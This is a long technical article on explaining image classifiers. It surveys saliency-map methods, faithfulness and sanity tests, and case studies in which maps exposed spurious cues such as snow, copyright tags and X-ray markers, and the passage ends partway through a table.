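# Choosing explanations of image classifiers for different users and tasks: saliency maps and finer-grained explanations

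## The questions people ask about an image classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, so nobody writes down rules for telling a spoonbill from a flamingo. Developers choose an architecture and a collection of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until it labels most of the images correctly. The developers can read every one of those numbers, but as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the numbers interact in ways that are almost impossible to follow from input to output, so developers are often the first to ask for an explanation.

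The most familiar kind of explanation is the saliency map (also called a heat map or attribution map), an image overlay that scores each pixel or region by its effect on the classifier's output. A map that is bright over a bird and dark over the sky suggests that the output depended on the bird. Researchers have published many methods for drawing these maps, but Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that there is no consensus on what the maps are for or which of a user's questions they answer. Other methods give more detail by naming the visual property that mattered, showing similar training images, or comparing the winning class with a rival. "Fine-grained" here refers to detail about which property of a region mattered and how, not to a map's pixel resolution.

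### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers, typically three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a large number wherever the patch beneath it matches the pattern the filter learned in training. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a feature map, or channel, and the numbers in it are activations. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to larger arrangements of these. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the last feature maps as coarser than the original image, because pooling layers have shrunk the grid, but richer in information that distinguishes classes.

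The final layer combines the activations into one number per class, called the class score or logit. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, write the whole process as ŷ = f(x), where x is the image and ŷ is a list of N scores for N classes. The prediction is the class with the largest score. A further step can turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Every image gets a score for every class, even classes it doesn't show, so a photograph of a spoonbill also has a flamingo score and a fox score. Contrastive explanations use these scores for other classes.

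During training, the procedure compares the scores with the correct label, computes a penalty for error, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty. The penalty depends only on the scores and the correct label, so the network can learn any pattern that correlates with the label, not just beaks or feathers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that a network trained on a poorly chosen set of images may classify anything in the sky as a bird and anything in water as a hippo.

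### Terms for sorting explanations

A local explanation concerns one output, such as the label given to one photograph, while a global explanation concerns the network's behaviour over many images, for instance that blue eyes generally raise the score for "Siberian husky". Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, add a second distinction, between post-hoc methods, which explain an already trained network, and networks that are interpretable by design, with an explanation built into the way they compute. Most saliency maps are local and post-hoc.

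Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly would be equal to the model and make it unnecessary. She recommends using built-in explanations wherever the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, agree that post-hoc methods lose information, but they say that claims of inherent interpretability need the same testing as any others. Researchers once regarded attention mechanisms (components that weight some parts of the input more than others) as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on that.

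Such a test concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg show how much the two can differ with an imaginary text classifier whose heat maps highlight random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with these maps than without them, because a sensible-looking map goes with a correct output. Yet the maps reveal nothing about how the classifier reached any particular output, so neither a user's approval nor a user's success shows that an explanation is faithful. Conversely, a map that highlights the reeds behind a bird looks like a bad explanation of "bird", but it may be an exact account of what a badly trained network does.

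Few explanations will pass a strict test of faithfulness on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than as all or nothing, and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and given inputs.

### One photograph of a spoonbill

AlRegib and Prabhushankar imagine different people asking about a network's correct classification of one photograph of a roseate spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a long flat bill.

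A child asks why a classifier labelled an image "spoonbill" and gets a saliency map with the bird's head and body highlighted. The map answers the where-question by showing which parts of the image affected the output. The child still has to recognise that those parts contain a flat beak and a round pink body.

That step is the what-question of which visual property in those parts the network responded to. The bird's body is pink, round and feathered, and a highlight covers all of these, so a network that responded only to pink could give the same highlight as one that responded only to the outline. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) try to answer the what-question by attaching named properties, such as "yellow beak", to the places where they occur.

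An ornithologist who knows that flamingos share the spoonbill's colour and body shape asks, "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" This is a contrastive why-question, in which the user wants to know why the network chose one class rather than a named alternative. The highlight then falls on the neck, because a flamingo's neck is S-shaped and this bird's is not. If the alternative is a fox, the highlight covers all the bird's body parts, even though the photograph, network and output are the same.

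AlRegib and Prabhushankar call these toy examples, but *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) produced an actual map for the flamingo contrast, with the neck highlighted, by modifying Grad-CAM, a standard saliency method. The map still only marks a region, and the ornithologist has to supply the words "no S-shape". A contrastive map narrows down where to look for the difference but may not show what the difference is.

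The breadth of the class also matters. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* separates "Why husky?" from "Why dog?" and notes that highlighted fur may help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. Someone who doesn't know which comparison the map belongs to can easily misread it.

### Three readings of "why does the network look there?"

People who have seen a saliency map often ask why the network looks at the highlighted region. A network processes every pixel, so "looks at" can only mean that this region affected the class score more than others did. Even with that correction, the question has three possible meanings, and each requires different evidence.

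On the property reading, the person wants to know which properties of the region affect the decision. One way to find out is to change only one property at a time. *Deep Learning for Physicists* suggests removing a cat's whiskers or changing its colour and seeing what happens to the cat score.

On the contrast reading, the person wants to know what separates this class from another. The answer can differ from the answer about properties, even for the same network and image. For example, pink may add a lot to the spoonbill score without separating spoonbill from flamingo, if it adds just as much to the flamingo score.

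The training reading asks how the network came to rely on the property in the first place, and here the evidence lies in the training images. Suppose that nearly every spoonbill in the collection stands in shallow water and few other birds do. Water then predicts the label, and training will strengthen the network's response to it. Water in this case is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a class in the training data but does not define it. Zednik reserves the word "why" for questions of roughly this kind, about regularities in the surroundings in which a system learned or operates. (His other terms do not match the ones above: his "what" covers the mapping from inputs to outputs, and his "where" refers to the hardware.)

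*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) includes an invented dialogue that combines these questions. A user asks why a program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. When the user asks how it arrived at eight, it highlights the legs it counted. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". Of these answers, a saliency map could have supplied only the highlighted legs.

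The dialogue is based on Miller's survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative, called the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the foil is leaving it closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning. Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes out of many, guided by the difference between what happened and the foil. To explain why something is a spider rather than a beetle, for example, they can cite the number of legs and leave out the eyes and wings. Miller calls simply displaying the chain of causes attribution, not explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable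 AI (XAI)* (2021) credits the point about contrast with inspiring much of the work on counterfactual explanations, which show what change to an image would have given it a different class. Some of the philosophers in Miller's survey deny that every why-question has a foil, and think that people also ask about plain facts out of curiosity. The evidence is also mostly about how people explain everyday events and actions, so applying it to image classifiers is a reasonable hypothesis that needs separate testing.

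### Four users, and the claim to examine

The natural way to interpret a question depends on who is asking. Zednik borrows a longer list of the kinds of people involved with a machine-learning system, from its creators to its examiners, but four kinds are enough for most image classifiers.

- The developer builds the network and repairs it. A typical worry is whether training has produced a bird classifier or a water classifier, and what to change in the data if it is the latter.
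- The domain expert knows the subject independently of the program: a radiologist with a diagnostic aid, or an ornithologist. This person has to decide whether to accept an output and can often fill in the missing property from experience, though perhaps not the property that the network used.
- The end user relies on the program for help with a task, often without such expertise. A beginner with Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, is one example. End users may want advice more than theory; somebody whose phone fails to recognise them mainly wants to know how to hold their face.
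- The person affected by a decision may never touch the program. A patient is in this position, or a loan applicant. Zednik argues that such a person needs to know which factors led to the outcome, such as a low income, and has little use for how the program encodes them.

One person can fit several descriptions. Kim and colleagues sorted the 20 Merlin users in their study by their knowledge of birds and, separately, of AI. Two had high knowledge of both, and two had high knowledge of birds but low knowledge of AI.

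The claim examined here is that marked regions may be enough for a developer who is checking what a network learned in training, but not for users who need to know why it made a decision. Whether the network relied on the object or the background is a question about location, and a developer can follow up a suspicious map by going through the training data. Other users usually can't do this, and their questions tend to be about properties or alternatives. Rudin supports the second part of the claim, arguing that a saliency map can help show which parts of an image a classifier ignores, but not how it uses the parts that matter.

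The claim is probably too simple. In Zednik's example of handwritten digits, the highlighted pixels trace the shape of a 2, so the map shows which property mattered as well as where it is. He expects maps to be of limited use when a network relies on features that people cannot easily recognise or name. Kim and colleagues mention a radiologist who may want to know which part of an image a diagnostic tool relies on, which is a where-question from a domain expert. A developer who finds the background highlighted still has to work out which property of the background mattered before fixing the data. How much a map explains seems to depend largely on whether the highlighted region contains one candidate property or several.

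### A toy example

With a real network it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right, because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. Two invented models get around this. Imagine a photograph of a bird with a yellow head and a dark mask across its face, in front of a bed of reeds. Three variables describe it:

- c = 1 if the head is yellow, and 0 if not;
- p = 1 if the head has a dark mask, and 0 if not;
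- r = 1 if there are reeds in the background, and 0 if not.

In this photograph all three equal 1. The colour and the mask occupy the same region, the head, while the reeds belong to the background. Each model chooses between two species, class A and class B, by computing a class score for each:

| | Score for class A | Score for class B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.5c + 0.5p + 0.5r | 2c + 0.5r |
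| Model 2 | 1c + 2p + 0.5r | 2c + 0.5r |

The number in front of each variable is how many points that property adds to the score when present. The two models score class B in the same way. For class A, Model 1 gives most weight to the yellow colour and Model 2 gives most weight to the mask. Real networks start from pixels and combine them in much more complicated ways, whereas the formulas here are enough to answer every question about regions, properties and contrasts. They are not enough to answer questions about training, because they don't show how either model learned its weights.

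## How saliency maps mark the regions that matter

Saying that part of an image "affected" a class score can mean that the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, that the score falls when a patch is removed, or that a pixel accounts for some share of the score. Two saliency maps of the same photograph and network can therefore differ without either containing an error. Researchers developed most of the methods below between 2013 and 2019, mainly for convolutional networks, and more recent work has mostly tested and adapted them.

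### The input gradient

The simplest map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel value changes. If S_c(x) is the score for class c on image x, pixel i gets the value

M_i = |∂S_c(x) / ∂x_i|

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the brightest pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. "Important" here means that the score is sensitive to the pixel, not that the pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives x no importance, even though x produced the entire output.

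Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients for many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and VarGrad uses the variance of those gradients instead.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional feature maps instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose these layers because their channels respond to things like object parts and still keep track of position. The method first gives each channel k a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the Z cells of that channel's grid A^k:

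α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the channels using these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose two 2×2 channels have activations [[4,0],[2,0]] and [[0,2],[2,0]] and weights 0.5 and −0.5. The second weight is negative, so activity in that channel counts against the class.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
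| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map is [[2,0],[0,0]], with only the upper-left cell lit. The lower-left cell is active in both channels, but its evidence for the class (+1) and against it (−1) cancels out. The upper-right cell contains only evidence against the class, which the ReLU removes. The lower-right cell is inactive. All three cells are dark on the map, so a dark area doesn't show that the network found nothing there.

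Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because negative cells are likely to belong to other objects, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. Grad-CAM marks a place as important when channels that on average raise the class score are active there. The averaging treats everything after the chosen layer as linear, which is exact for networks that only average the last feature maps and take a weighted sum, but approximate for others.

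### Masking parts of the image

Occlusion requires no access to the network's internals. A program slides a grey square over the image and records how far the class probability f falls at each position:

importance of patch P = f(x) − f(x with P greyed out)

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replace the single square with thousands of random masks. Each mask starts as a 7×7 grid of cells, and each cell is on or off with equal probability. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount, multiplies the image by it and runs the classifier on the result. With N masks M_1 to M_N, the value at pixel λ is

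S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average mask value, which corrects for how often a pixel stays visible. The result for each pixel is the average probability of the class when it is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

Occlusion and RISE can disagree when evidence is redundant. If a photograph shows two spoonbills, hiding one may barely lower the predicted probability of "spoonbill", so occlusion could mark neither bird. RISE often hides one bird while leaving the other visible, so it can mark both.

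### Sharing out the score

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the image x with a baseline image x′, usually plain black. It moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the one-input example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives x a value of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The values for all pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A pixel is therefore "important" if it accounts for a large share of the difference in output between this image and the baseline.

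The choice of baseline therefore affects the map. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black has x_i − x′_i = 0 and gets no credit, however the network uses it. The toy bird's dark face mask would be almost blank on this map, even for Model 2, which relies on the mask most.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced, shares out the score by working backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* gives one common rule:

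R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (Σ_i′ z_i′j + ε · sign(Σ_i′ z_i′j))] R_j

where z_ij is what unit i sent to unit j, and ε is a constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. Leaving ε aside, a unit with relevance 6 that received 3 from one unit and 1 from another passes back 4.5 and 1.5. Positive relevance at a pixel counts for the class and negative relevance against it. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the principle behind this as conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer add up to the class score.

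Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs on every possible input. This is a fault if the map is meant to explain how outputs depend on inputs, but arguably not if it is meant to describe the computation inside the network, since the two networks may reach the same outputs in different ways.

Two methods can each distribute the full score among the inputs but divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, which determines the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Some proofs show that only Integrated Gradients satisfies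 certain lists of reasonable conditions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Coarse maps and sharp maps

A Grad-CAM map has only as many cells as the last feature map, 14×14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so it looks like a blurred patch over the animal. But it depends strongly on the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, traces whiskers and fur in detail, but its maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical.

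Guided Grad-CAM combines the coarse map, which provides the class information, with the sharp map, which provides the detail, by multiplying them pixel by pixel. For the class "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

FGVis, from Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gets detail by searching for a mask. In its deletion version, the search keeps as much of the image as possible while destroying the evidence for the class:

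m* = argmax_m { φ(m) + λ‖m‖₁ }

The mask m has a number between 0 and 1 for each colour value of each pixel. The term φ(m) is large when the classifier no longer recognises the class in the masked image, and ‖m‖₁ is large when most of the image remains. The pixels that the mask removes form the explanation.

A search this free can create patterns that fool the network. When Wagner and colleagues asked for an explanation of a class that wasn't in the picture, such as a limousine in a photograph of a lizard, a search with no safeguard against such patterns produced one for all 1,000 test images. They then let the masked image activate a unit only if the original image did, and no more strongly. This reduced the success rate of false explanations to between 0% and 0.2%, depending on the network.

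The resulting maps can follow the wires of a fence, but they still show only where the important regions are. A thin bright line along a bird's neck, for example, does not show whether the neck's curve or its contrast with the background mattered. When a network labelled a photograph of sheep "cow", Petsiuk and colleagues produced a map that highlighted the black sheep. They suggested that the training data contained few black sheep, but they had to infer the role of colour themselves because the map showed only the animal's location.

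FGVis is a partial exception, because it has a separate mask for each colour channel. Its explanations of school buses kept the yellow, while those of minivans consisted mostly of edges. Wagner and colleagues treated this as a first indication that colour matters more for school buses, and tested it by swapping the colour channels of correctly classified images. On average, 83.3% of 21 minivans kept their label but only 8.3% of 42 school buses did, which is much stronger evidence than the maps alone.

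### Vision transformers

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from every other token. The original design also has a class token, which collects information from the patches. The network computes its class scores from this token.

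Gradients and masking work on these networks without modification, since they need only an input and a score. Grad-CAM needs someone to arrange the patch tokens back into a grid. Attention rollout is a method specific to transformers, which multiplies the attention weights from layer to layer:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_(L−1), with R_0 = I

A_L is the matrix of attention weights in layer L, averaged over the layer's attention heads, and the identity matrix I accounts for what each token carries forward unchanged. The class token's row of the last matrix becomes the map. The formula doesn't use a class score, so the map is the same for every class. AttnLRP, which extends relevance propagation to attention, does start from a class score.

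Several later transformers have no class token and compute attention differently, for example only within small windows. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) could apply rollout and AttnLRP to only one of the seven transformers they studied.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of faithfulness that don't depend on whether a map looks sensible to people. The deletion test removes pixels in the map's order of importance, most important first, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the probability curve. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred copy of the image in the same order, so a large area is better.

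The starting image and the filler both matter. On a plain canvas, an oval group of inserted pixels can look like a balloon to the classifier, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blur. They use a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. These are the scores for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the ImageNet photo collection:

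| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| FGVis | 0.064 | not reported |

Wagner and colleagues, who reported the FGVis score, attribute its lead to finer detail. However, FGVis searches directly for pixels whose removal sharply lowers the classifier's score for the class, which is close to what the test measures, so the lead is weaker evidence than it appears.

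Removing pixels also raises more general problems. Sundararajan and colleagues note of an earlier test of this kind that the score may drop simply because the network has never seen such an unnatural image. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few pixels largely determine both scores. In its insertion results, occlusion did worse than a random baseline on three of four networks, although it had come close to Grad-CAM in Petsiuk and colleagues' version of the test.

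*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that the deletion test favours concentrated maps and the insertion test favours spread-out ones. It argues for deletion because the tested images stay closer to the original, but deletion is also the test on which its own method did best. A method's rank on either test therefore depends partly on how concentrated or spread out its maps are.

### Randomisation tests

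Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test whether a map depends at all on what the network learned. Their first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, working from the output layer down to the first, and compares each new map with the original. The second trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels. A map that hardly changes in either test can't help much in finding out what the network learned.

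The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change, however much of the network was randomized. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its positive and negative values were scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so someone looking only at brightness could miss the difference. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

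The attractive detail in Guided Grad-CAM may therefore come from edges in the photograph instead of from anything the network learned about cats.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the images. Its modified tests use pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label, so a trained network has to rely on a particular region, while a random network doesn't. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests. The original failure therefore does not show that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the network in every setting, though it is still a good reason for caution with ordinary photographs. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the network and still describe it badly.

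### Which methods hold up on newer networks

The broadest recent comparison is an August 2026 preprint by Nishankar and colleagues, who ran 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers, using 1,000 images. A method's rank on one network was a poor guide to its rank on another. When they ranked the methods by how often the brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object, the average correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

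That box test is easy to pass, since the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. Nishankar and colleagues also measured what fraction of each map's total brightness lay within the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18.

| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (original transformer design) | Swin-B (windowed attention) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
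| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM works well in every column except the last, EfficientViT, where the map's peak misses the object. EfficientViT uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, and its final features were spread more evenly over the image than Swin's, which may be why the peak is misplaced. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, but on Swin-B its maps sometimes changed enormously after tiny changes to the image. RISE was the most stable method overall. Rollout was even more stable on the one transformer where it applied, mainly because its maps were nearly flat.

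The study used a single random seed, and the networks differ in size as well as design, so the large failures are more trustworthy than the small differences. Its main faithfulness measure did not distinguish between the methods (p = 0.57). That measure changed 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, which may be too little to affect the score.

The methods did differ on a test that removes whole patches. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) blanked out all 196 patches of a transformer's input one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and used the difference between the two areas as the score. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34, AGCAM (an earlier transformer method) 0.37, and BiCAM (the paper's own method) 0.38. Rollout's last place is consistent with its flat maps in the August study. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM is small and was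 measured by BiCAM's own developers.

Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a fast default except on networks with linear attention. It took about 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 11 seconds for occlusion. But they based the recommendation largely on testing whether maps fall on the object, and Petsiuk and colleagues had already objected that such a test penalises a map for correctly showing that a network relies on the background.

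## Checking a trained network with saliency maps

After training an image classifier, a developer usually measures its accuracy on new images. These often come from the same collection as the training images, so a spurious cue can appear with the same label in both sets and go unnoticed. A bird classifier that uses water to recognize spoonbills will do well on the test as long as the spoonbills there also stand in water. A saliency map may show that the water affected the classifier's score for "spoonbill" even when the predicted label is correct.

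### The procedure

Published checks of this kind differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

1. State where legitimate evidence could lie, such as the bird's body or, for a pneumonia classifier, mainly the lungs. It is best to do this before seeing any maps, because people can think of a reason for almost any highlighted region afterwards.
2. Compute maps for many images of each class, including some that the network got wrong.
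3. Look for maps with a lot of weight outside the expected region.
4. Remove the suspected cue from images that contain it, insert it into images that don't, and record how the output changes.
5. Correct the training data, retrain the network, and test it on images in which the cue no longer goes with the label.

The second step requires many images because a network can rely on a shortcut that doesn't appear in every map, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out. The paper's method sums each map's values within meaningful segments of the image and tabulates the totals across images.

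For the third step, a developer with an outline of the object can compute the share of the map that lies outside it:

outside share = (sum of M_i over pixels outside the object) / (sum of M_i over all pixels)

Some weight outside the object is normal, since Grad-CAM's blurred patches spill over the object's edge and gradient maps have specks everywhere. Comparing the share of weight outside the object across images, or with another network trained for the same task, is more informative than using a fixed cut-off.

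The fourth step is needed because a marked region may not affect the decision. Both toy models add 0.5 points to class A when there are reeds, so a map for class A could mark them. But the reeds also add 0.5 points to class B. Removing them lowers Model 1's scores from 3.5 and 2.5 to 3 and 2, so class A still wins by one point. The developer should therefore record the gap between the two scores as well as one class's score.

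A saliency map can give a developer enough information to reject a network when the marked region contains nothing that could justify the label. For example, if the map for a photograph of a horse marks only a corner containing letters, edges and a patch of white, it doesn't show which of these the network used. The developer can reject the network anyway, because none of them makes the animal in the middle a horse. But if the map marks only the horse, the developer still can't tell whether the network used a sensible property of the horse.

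### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

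They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky on snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing the images again with maps from LIME, a masking method. LIME divides an image into segments, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs to estimate each segment's effect.

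| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This test was easier than most real checks. The students had two helpful errors to look at, the snow filled a large part of the picture, and nearly half of them had suspected it before they saw a map. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the images twice without maps, though the maps probably still account for much of the change.

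*LIMEtree* (2020) raises a doubt about the map itself. LIME hid each segment by filling it with its average colour, but a snowy segment filled with off-white still looks like snow, so the estimated effect of the snow depends on the filler. This weakens the explanation more than the conclusion about the classifier, because the classifier's answers on the 60 further photographs are separate evidence. Those answers don't show whether it responds to snow in particular or to light backgrounds in general, but neither would be a good reason to call an animal a wolf.

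### The copyright tag on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a cue that nobody had planted. The paper compares a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that works from statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate on the test images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For certain horse photographs, however, LRP marked the horse and rider for the neural network but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a copyright tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class.

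Cutting the tag out of the horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision, which shows that it depended on the tag in those images. The same edit left the neural network's decision almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse", so the tag could produce the label without a horse.

If one horse image in five has a tag, a developer who looks at three random horse images will see no tag about half the time. With ten images, the chance of missing it is still about 11%. Looking at every map would avoid this but takes too long for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a relevance map for each image of a class, lowers the maps' resolution, and groups the ones with similar patterns. A person then looks at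 examples from each group and decides whether the pattern is acceptable.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse images into four groups. One marked the horse and rider, two marked the tag (in portrait and in landscape images), and the fourth marked wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The hurdles are harder to judge than the tag because they are real evidence that a horse may be nearby, but a classifier that relies on them could fail on a horse in a field.

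SpRAy also exposed a cue used by the neural network, which had seemed the better of the two classifiers. Some of the network's maps for aeroplanes marked the border of the image. The network accepted only square inputs, so preprocessing had padded the images at the edges, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this cue.

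### Doctors, nurses and a cue on the person

In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues report a case that includes the retraining step. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a popular search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. It labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles.

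Selvaraju and colleagues then counted the people in the training images. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

This case depends less on the map than the horse case does. A face is part of the person the network has to classify, so a mark there isn't an obvious error. The network could have been responding to age, expression or a surgical cap. The map was useful for deciding what to count in the training images, but it took that count and the pattern of mistakes to connect the mark to gender.

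### Markers on COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and checked what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-positive X-rays, many from figures in publications, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Since the positive and negative images came from separate sources, any systematic difference between the sources could predict the label. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

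DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images, in this case COVID-negative radiographs. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently also laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. Others highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in these places.

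To confirm the role of the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. They measured the change in log odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.7. Any pasted patch might change the output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
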